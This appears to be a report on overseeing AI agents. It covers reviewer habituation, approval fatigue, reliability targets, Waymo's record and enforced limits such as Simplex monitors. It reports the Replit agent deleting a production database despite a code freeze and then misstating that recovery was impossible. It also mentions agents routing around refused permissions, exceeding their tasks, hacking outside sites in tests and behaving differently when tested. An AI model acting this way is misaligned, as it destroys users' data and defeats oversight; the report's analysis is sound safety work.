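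Most of what agents did through the API seemed fairly safe. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, seemed irreversible, though some may have taken place in tests. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

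The study covers one company's models over a few months. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls and almost all Claude Code use, and code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. The API sample also gives extra weight to long jobs with many tool calls. Some agents that seemed to act alone may have had their work reviewed later.

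### Active monitoring or habit

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that users move, with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less often. OpenAI's researchers also seem to have kept watching their agents, since they intervened in more than half of the successful longer tasks.

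The extra interruptions may not reflect closer supervision. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions may simply replace refusals once users stop approving each step. Users supplied context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions, and some stopped Claude because it was slow or because they already had what they needed. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. The two averages may also describe different people, some who watch closely and others who approve everything and leave the room.

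The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have given up earlier. The main gap is that nobody counted the mistakes users missed, so a person could interrupt 9% of turns and still overlook most of the serious errors.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of habit in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers worked on public software projects, and each had reviewed at least ten submissions from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. The change was larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

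| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The submissions did not get shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that submissions spent longer in a queue and that reviewers then gave them less attention. They think habit under a growing workload fits the pattern better than well-earned trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

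That last argument is not very strong. Reviewers generally comment to point out problems, so better code would lead to both more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions.

Users' accounts support the habit explanation more directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, participants described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than trust, and software that offers the agent more freedom on that basis could be relying on a user who has stopped reading the prompts.

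### Work that looks finished

A better test is to plant mistakes and see who finds them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and physiological responses.

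Participants readily spotted the faults when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and still felt highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. For the customer accounts, a generic check would confirm that the database still opens and the duplicate count has fallen. The user would have to look at some families' accounts to find out whether the agent had merged fathers with their sons.

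This could reconcile the two readings of Anthropic's data. Experienced users may well monitor actively, and interrupt when an agent gets stuck or a test fails, but miss errors that produce no visible sign. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of AI fit this explanation. One did not go through much of an agent's work unless it wasn't working, and another watched YouTube while a coding agent ran. Some chose to check less when little was at stake, which is reasonable. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, for example when one discovered that an AI had cited a nonexistent article.

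A better display may not make people more accurate when they check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of this kind of checking. Participants missed small errors with large effects when they used an existing display that listed the agent's steps and summaries in detail. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The time saved is useful, but people who feel more confident without being more accurate might check less.

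These were mostly short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that oversight research consists largely of theoretical arguments and experiments like these, and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI in their own work. Someone who will have to answer customers' complaints may check more carefully than a laboratory volunteer, but will also have more distractions.

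### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before it happens, but each additional prompt makes the user less likely to read the next. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt gave too little information, such as a routine-looking command to run a script with no sign that the script deletes files. Since these are all reports of harm, they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

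*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways developers have tried to reduce the number of approval prompts. An "always allow" button saves the most effort but gradually widens what the agent may do. Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one large one. A sandbox is a software boundary around what the agent can reach. The agent can act freely inside it, but the protection depends on someone having set the boundary correctly. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

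Another option is to have software judge each action's risk and stop only the dangerous ones. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding tool Cursor does this with a small AI model. Actions already covered by an approved list or a sandbox go ahead without review. The model checks the rest and blocks about 4% of them. It gives the agent the reason for each block, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Previously, some business customers had seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak do not report what share of dangerous actions the model lets through, so it is unclear whether users have less protection now that they see fewer prompts.

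Even a well-designed permission prompt may not keep an agent to its task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. For example, an agent asked to merge duplicate customer records could also standardise everyone's address, and no prompt would appear if it already had permission to edit the records. Agents also look for another route when a user refuses permission, so a refusal blocks only that particular step.

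### How many agents one person can oversee

A person who attends to agents only when they stop or finish can run several at once. Suppose each agent works alone for *W* minutes and then needs *A* minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts *W* + *A* minutes and takes *A* minutes of the person's time, so one person can keep at most (*W* + *A*) / *A* agents busy. The limit is four both for agents that run for 45 seconds and need 15 seconds of reading and for agents that run for 45 minutes and need 15 minutes of review. Longer unsupervised runs let a person oversee more agents only if review time grows by a smaller proportion than run time.

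The real limit is lower. Agents do not finish at convenient intervals, so some will wait while the person deals with others. Switching between them also takes time, because the person has to recover the situation awareness that Bainbridge's operators built up before a shift. If that adds five minutes to each 15-minute review, the limit falls from four agents to three. Several agents may also fail at the same time. If four agents share a customer database and it locks, all four will need help at once, which will overload a person who could manage them on an ordinary day.

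Systems of similar ability can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation called READY in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A person who can review 100 tasks a day could therefore oversee about 255 tasks from the first system or 338 from the second. One possible reason is that some systems are better at flagging their doubtful results, so people spend less time reviewing good ones.

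These calculations assume that reviewers catch the mistakes in front of them, but the experiments with silent defects give reason to doubt that. In practice, agents in 68% of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This doesn't establish a safe number of agents per person, but it suggests that few organisations were relying on one person to supervise many long, independent jobs.

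*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither reviewing finished work nor testing agents in advance will reliably catch their errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. This closer supervision takes more time per agent. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. A new reviewer has had less time to form habits, but also knows less about the work. For example, someone who takes over the customer accounts on Thursday may be the first to question merging a father's account with his son's, but won't know that the agent changed its matching rule on Tuesday unless the previous reviewer mentions it.

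## How much reliability is enough and how testing can show it

If reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, the agent has to make fewer mistakes. The number it can safely make depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often somebody catches it in time.

### The failure rate a user can accept

Let *L* be the loss from a failure that nobody puts right, *d* the probability that someone catches a failure and undoes it in time, and *T* the average loss per command that the user will tolerate. If the agent fails with probability *p*, the average loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. To keep this at or below *T*, the user needs

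*p* ≤ *T* / ((1 − *d*)*L*)

Suppose losing the customer database would cost a company $1 million, and the company accepts an average loss of $10 per command in return for the work saved.

| Chance that someone catches and undoes the failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |

A company that removes a check that works 90% of the time therefore needs an agent that fails a tenth as often.

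The check works only if someone notices the failure and can reverse it. If reviewers notice 90% of failures but the backup can reverse only half of those, *d* is 45% and the limit is 1 in 55,000. Perfect reviewers would relax the limit only to 1 in 50,000, whereas a perfect backup would relax it to 1 in 10,000. The company should also remeasure *d* when it adopts a better agent, because people may check less carefully once failures become rare.

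The tolerable loss per command depends on how many commands the company gives. At 100 commands a day, a loss of $10 per command comes to $365,000 a year. A company willing to lose only $3,650 a year can tolerate a loss of ten cents per command, which makes every limit in the table a hundred times stricter.

These limits apply only to failures that would cost $1 million. If a wrong merge costs $2,000 and nobody checks, the same $10 allows one wrong merge in 200 commands. An agent can fail in both ways, so the company should add up *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for each kind of failure and keep the total below *T*. Agents' measured success rates can't be compared directly with the limits in the table, because an unfinished task usually costs far less than a lost database.

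### When the average loss is the wrong measure

The formula treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10. Like the rule for deciding when to ask, it suits a large company that can absorb an occasional disaster, but not a small one that the loss would bankrupt.

Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of the same agent, and a faulty update makes every copy delete its company's database on the same night, for a total loss of $1 billion. Each company's average loss could be the same if the failures were spread over many years, but an insurer or a government would care a great deal about the difference.

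Some harms have no agreed monetary value or fall on people who never gave the command. An agent that deletes a hospital's allergy records could kill a patient, and the hospital can't justify that death by the hours the agent saved its staff. Rabanser and colleagues, who left safety out of their overall reliability score, recommend treating any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Engineers in dangerous industries similarly limit the probability of the worst failures, however much money a higher limit would save.

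### Targets in aviation, rail and nuclear power

The table lists several such ceilings. The airliner, train and air traffic figures come from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The nuclear figures come from its follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). The last two rows give the limits for SIL 4, the strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

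| System | Highest acceptable rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Civil airliner | 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour | Catastrophic failure conditions, excluding software faults |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 10<sup>−12</sup> per hour | Failures |
| US air traffic control computer | 10<sup>−7</sup> of the time (3 seconds a year) | Time out of service |
| Protection system, Sizewell B reactor | 10<sup>−7</sup> per demand | Failures to act when needed |
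| Protection system, proposed UK EPR reactor | 10<sup>−9</sup> per demand | Failures to act when needed |
| SIL 4, needed at most once a year | 10<sup>−4</sup> per demand | Dangerous failures to act when needed |
| SIL 4, needed more often or continuously | 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour | Dangerous failures |

The two SIL 4 limits are nearly equivalent when a plant needs its safety system once a year, because failing at one demand in 10,000 then means one failure in 10,000 years, or about 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. At the same rate per demand, an agent that receives 100 commands a day would fail between three and four times a year. A reliability target therefore has to state whether it is per demand or per hour. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the SIL 4 limit as a probability below 10<sup>−5</sup> without saying which they mean, and that figure matches neither limit.

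The strictest limit calculated for the customer database, 1 failure in 100,000 commands, is much looser than the airliner target of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. If each command takes three hours, that is about 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> failures per hour, over 3,000 times the airliner rate. Airliners need the stricter target because they fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, even at 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

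The airliner target excludes software faults because nobody knew how to show that software met it. In their follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini summarise the aviation guidance of the time: the software must have a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that it does, and it will be certified by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this summary a caricature.

A reliability target can also come from how well people do the same work. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. By that standard, a company could accept an agent that loses the database less often than its staff do, provided it knows how often the staff lose it.

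### What a clean test record proves

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent test commands without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the agent completes all *n* commands without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. This result is known as the rule of three.

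A company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Without a human check, the limit in the example is 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 failure-free trials to show. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials.

An agent that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If its failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 100,000 commands has a 74% chance. To be fairly confident of passing, the developer needs an agent that is much more reliable than the target.

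If each trial takes three hours, 30,000 of them would keep one agent busy for more than ten years, but 100 copies could finish in 38 days. Human employees can't be copied to speed up testing in this way. It is harder to ensure that the trials resemble the commands users will really give and that failures are independent. A job with 2,000 merges that all follow one matching rule is closer to a single trial than to 2,000. The tester must also recognise every failure. If the grader misses half of them, a clean record is consistent with a failure rate twice as high as it would be with a perfect grader. The calculation also doesn't hold for a system that behaves better when it recognises a test.

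### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Under the rule of three, it takes many trials to show that a system meets an ordinary business target, and it is impractical to show that one meets an aviation target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

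Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must have already seen a billion, or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test.

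Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, and those that remain can be very rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

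Engineers often build reliable hardware from unreliable parts by adding spares. This method relies on the parts failing independently, but separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. AI agents have the same weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together.

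Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input and can be tested very quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure from a system that fails at the same target rate. An agent may get only a few commands a day, but most of this advantage is lost when each test takes hours.

Evidence such as a developer's past record or mathematical proofs about parts of the software can add to what testing shows. A past record helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has produced an adequate system ten times out of ten, and there was no earlier reason to trust or distrust the method, the next system has an 11 in 12 chance of being adequate. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but they judged that it would still fall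 well short of the strictest targets.

Researchers disagree about whether to quantify software reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some respected practitioners consider this wasteful and a temptation to self-delusion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, by Ashmore (2014), argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508 reflects both views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

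Littlewood and Strigini deny setting a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can show. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect, and cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. As the number of trials grows, however, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the program marks the answers correctly. An agent developer who runs 300,000 trials in a copy of a customer database may have a good estimate of how the agent performs in that copy, but a much poorer one of how it would handle real customers.

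### When the system or its work changes

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. They recommend that a developer who changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow retest whatever parts the change affects.

A new model can be better on average and still fail more often in the way that matters most. A more persistent model, for example, might make fewer wrong merges but be more likely to unlock a database that someone had locked on purpose. A thousand trials of the old model without a failure do not establish how often the new one would do this.

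The failure rate can also change when the agent stays the same but its mix of jobs changes. Suppose an agent fails at one in 100,000 ordinary jobs but one in 100 jobs that involve deleting records. If deletions make up 1% of its jobs, it fails about once in 9,100 jobs. If satisfied users trust it with more deletions, and the share rises to 10%, it fails about once in 990. The overall failure rate is then about nine times as high, even though the earlier test results were correct.

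Collecting the evidence through ordinary use may take longer than a model stays in service. At 100 commands a day, a company would need more than eight years to reach 300,000 commands. It would probably replace the model many times before then, and it can't simply add the old model's clean record to the new one's.

Old results still have some value, because engineers have good reason to trust a design that differs only slightly from a proven one. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also warn that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

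### Waymo's record on city streets

Robotaxis are the best example of how these calculations work in practice. A passenger names a destination, and the car chooses the route, the lanes and the speed. Nobody in the car is ready to take over.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

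By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company says this is still too few miles to compare deaths alone, so it compares more common kinds of crash.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), by the miles its cars have driven. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate to account for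 them. It doesn't adjust the human rates for the other two categories in the table, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

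The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement. For a ten-mile ride, the risk of a crash with a serious injury or death is about one in nine million, compared with one in 480,000 for human drivers.

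The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. One likely reason is that a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

Waymo analysed its own data, but its methods are published and peer-reviewed, and anyone can download the figures. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

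Some of the human drivers in Waymo's comparison are drunk or distracted, and many drive old cars. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of newer cars using claims from 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models, almost the same as the 92% reduction relative to all cars.

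The result also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drove. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped. Most of the analysis pools every version of the software, so the 271.3 million miles are not a test of the version now on the road. Waymo evaluates each new version before release and explains why it considers the version safe enough in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. It does not treat the crash comparison as proof that a new version is safe enough.

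The record also includes the work of remote staff. When a car meets a confusing or unusual situation, it can contact a person for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this help has been part of its design from the beginning and has allowed it to expand safely. The crash rates therefore measure how cars and staff perform together, not how the cars would perform if nobody answered.

### Failures that the crash figures miss

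Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones. In a June recall filing, it described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It resumed freeway rides later that year.

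The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it starting 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

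Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over these incidents, and again because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed the recall notice. It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane fault and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

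None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed the crash figures even if those figures had covered freeways. They were still dangerous, because people work in closed lanes. Crash figures alone can miss a fault until somebody is hurt. Unlike one driver's bad habit, the fault also affected the whole fleet, because all the cars run closely related software.

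Waymo's fix for a second fault may not have worked. In late 2025 the company updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. This doesn't prove that the update made no difference, because the fleet was also growing and the cars presumably encountered more buses.

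The closed-lane count also omits how many closures the cars met. Eleven incidents in under six weeks would be a terrible record over 100 closures and a much better one over 100,000. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI failures in general seldom include the number of opportunities to fail.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before freeway rides can resume in California. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car. By the rule of three, passing 3,000 varied lane closures without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one in 1,000. If Waymo changed the relevant software after 2,000 closures, it would have to start counting again. Keeping the cars off freeways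 in the meantime prevents these failures without requiring such evidence.

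## Limits and proofs that hold when the system errs

A ban on freeway driving prevents freeway crashes no matter how the car's software would behave there. The ban is one kind of guarantee, which is a bound on failure or harm stated with the conditions under which it holds. Guarantees from test records and conformal prediction hold only if future commands resemble past ones. Guarantees from enforced limits, backup controllers and mathematical proofs depend on other conditions, which people can often check before the agent starts work.

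### Limits on what a mistake can do

An enforced limit is one the agent can't override, because something outside the agent, such as the database or the mail server, refuses the action. The table shows how several common limits apply to the customer accounts. It also includes backups and undo, which reduce the harm afterwards.

| Limit | For the customer accounts | Failure it bounds | What can still happen |
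|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's login can edit customer records but can't reach the mail server or the backups | Unwanted emails and destroyed backups | Bad merges, which the login allows |
| Volume cap | The database refuses more than 50 merges until a person releases the next batch | A wrong matching rule applied to every customer | All of the first 50 merges are wrong |
| Spending cap | The agent can spend $100 on a paid address-checking service | A runaway bill | The agent wastes the $100 |
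| Backup | A separate program copies the records every hour | Loss of the order histories | The company loses up to an hour of new orders |
| Staged changes | The agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live database only after checks | Half-finished merges and errors that the checks detect | A wrong merge passes the checks |
| Undo | The company can separate merged accounts for 30 days | Wrong merges that somebody notices in that time | Tom Reid has already read Anna's order history |

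Limits reduce the size of a loss, so an agent can be safe enough with less evidence of reliability. For the company that could lose $1 million and has no human check, limits that keep the loss below $100,000 would raise the acceptable failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Showing that the agent meets the new rate would take 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 300,000.

If each wrong merge costs $2,000, a cap of 50 merges means the agent can do at most $100,000 of damage through merges before a person looks at the results. Without the cap, it could do $4 million of damage by getting all 2,000 merges wrong. The limit holds even if the agent is trying to do harm. But the cap has to cover all agents together, because ten agents with separate caps could make 500 bad merges.

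The review between batches helps only if it reveals the fault. Suppose the agent's matching rule is wrong for 5% of pairs. A random batch of 20 merges has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong merge, and a batch of 60 has a 95% chance. But if the agent starts with the easiest pairs, the first batch may contain no mistakes, so the user should have a program pick the pairs at random.

Each of these limits is only as reliable as the software that implements it. A backup gives little protection if the agent's login can delete it, or if nobody has tried to restore it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked outside sites during internal tests, so a capable agent might find a flaw that the people who built a boundary missed.

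### Eleven warnings in capital letters

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from requests in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr's account of the incident lists 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses.

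Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted running unauthorised commands and violating an instruction not to proceed without human approval. The agent also said it had panicked when its database queries returned no results, though a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

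The warnings did not change what the agent could do. It had direct access to the database, and Lemkin had not realised that it used the same one for development and live data. According to SaaStr, Replit's platform gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

Written prohibitions make violations rarer. In the AM-Bench experiment on missing information, agents with complete instructions obeyed their constraints in 98.7% of runs. But at that rate, if violations were independent, an agent would have a 27% chance of carrying out 100 commands without a violation. An agent whose login can't delete anything can't use that login to violate a ban on deleting, however many commands it receives.

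The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it anyway. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have lacked the information to answer correctly. A user who trusted that answer might have abandoned data that still existed. Users should learn from a source other than the agent how to restore their data, preferably before they need to.

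Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said, in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the company had begun separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. It can edit a development database and has read-only access to a copy of the live data. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. Replit can recover an entire production database for seven days after it is deleted.

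This separation would have stopped the 2025 deletion, but it leaves other ways to lose data. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the change as a rename when publishing, the data in that column disappears. The agent also writes the app, which can change live data once published, so a faulty button for removing inactive customers could erase active ones.

Undo also has to cover everything that changed. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include an app's code, files, connected databases and conversation with the agent. If a snapshot contained only the code, the restored program could depend on a database column that no longer exists.

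### A simple controller in reserve

Aircraft can't stop in flight while someone restores a backup, so engineers protect them with a second controller. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and introduces it with the example of sorting a list.

Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

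A flight controller's commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a particular command is right. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. A state is recoverable if the simple, trusted controller could keep the system safe from then on. The architecture repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
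2. A monitor works out which states the system could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the monitor allows the command.
4. If any of them is not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

A system can be unharmed but no longer recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from a wall it is undamaged, but no controller can brake hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the complex controller commands a constant speed. At 28 metres the monitor allows this, because the car will have 26 metres left at the next check. At 26 metres it doesn't, because the car would have only 24 left, so the simple controller brakes and the car stops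 one metre from the wall.

The proof of safety is short. The system starts in a recoverable state, and every command that the monitor allows keeps it in one. When the monitor rejects a command, the simple controller takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the system safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network, a person or a program full of faults. Sha's examples include a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine. Patients' behavior can't be verified, so the pump has to be safe however they press the button.

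Sha considers the Boeing 777 a good example of the principle. Its sophisticated normal controller was new, while its secondary controller follows the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, the simple controller acts in time, and it works despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. An accounts agent with administrator rights would break the first condition, because it could edit the program that monitors it.

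Recoverable states are easier to define for an aircraft than for office work. A small set of numbers, such as speed, height and orientation, describes most of what matters about an aircraft's motion. Sensors measure these numbers, the equations of flight predict how they will change, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure.

For the customer accounts, a company could define a state as recoverable if the live database and its backup together contain every order. The simple controller would be a program that stops the agent and restores any missing records. This would protect the order histories well, but the harm from a merge also depends on what customers have read and how they react. No sensor measures these effects, no equation predicts them, and no controller can undo them.

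A fallback can itself do damage. If a program restores Monday's backup on Thursday, it loses every order customers have placed since Monday unless it first saves them elsewhere. An aircraft can fall back on a simple controller that keeps flying it from its present position, but a company may have no action that is safe in every situation.

### From a goal to a proof

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as required in every case, including those no tester thought of. Someone first has to turn the goal into a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check.

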